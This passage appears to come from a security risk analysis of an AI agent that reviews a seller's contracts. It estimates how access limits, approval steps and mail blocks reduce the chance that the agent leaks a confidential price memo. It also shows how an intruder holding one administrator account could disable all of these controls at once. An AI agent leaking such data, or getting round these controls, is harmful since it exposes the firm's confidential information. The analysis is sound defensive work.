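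The easiest improvement is to keep the price memo out of the agent's reach, since the agent rarely needs it to review the seller's contracts. If that access limit fails one time in ten, independently of the other controls, the risk falls to 0.28%. When the limit holds, the agent may still send the seller's own contracts back to the seller, which is embarrassing but reveals little.

Separate layers don't help if one administrator account controls the document permissions, the agent's tools and the mail rules. An intruder with that account can give the agent access to the memo, turn off approval and remove the mail block in a few minutes. If this happens in 1% of attacks, the total risk is about 1.3%, and most of it comes from the account. The firm should split those powers between at least two people before it pays for a fourth layer.
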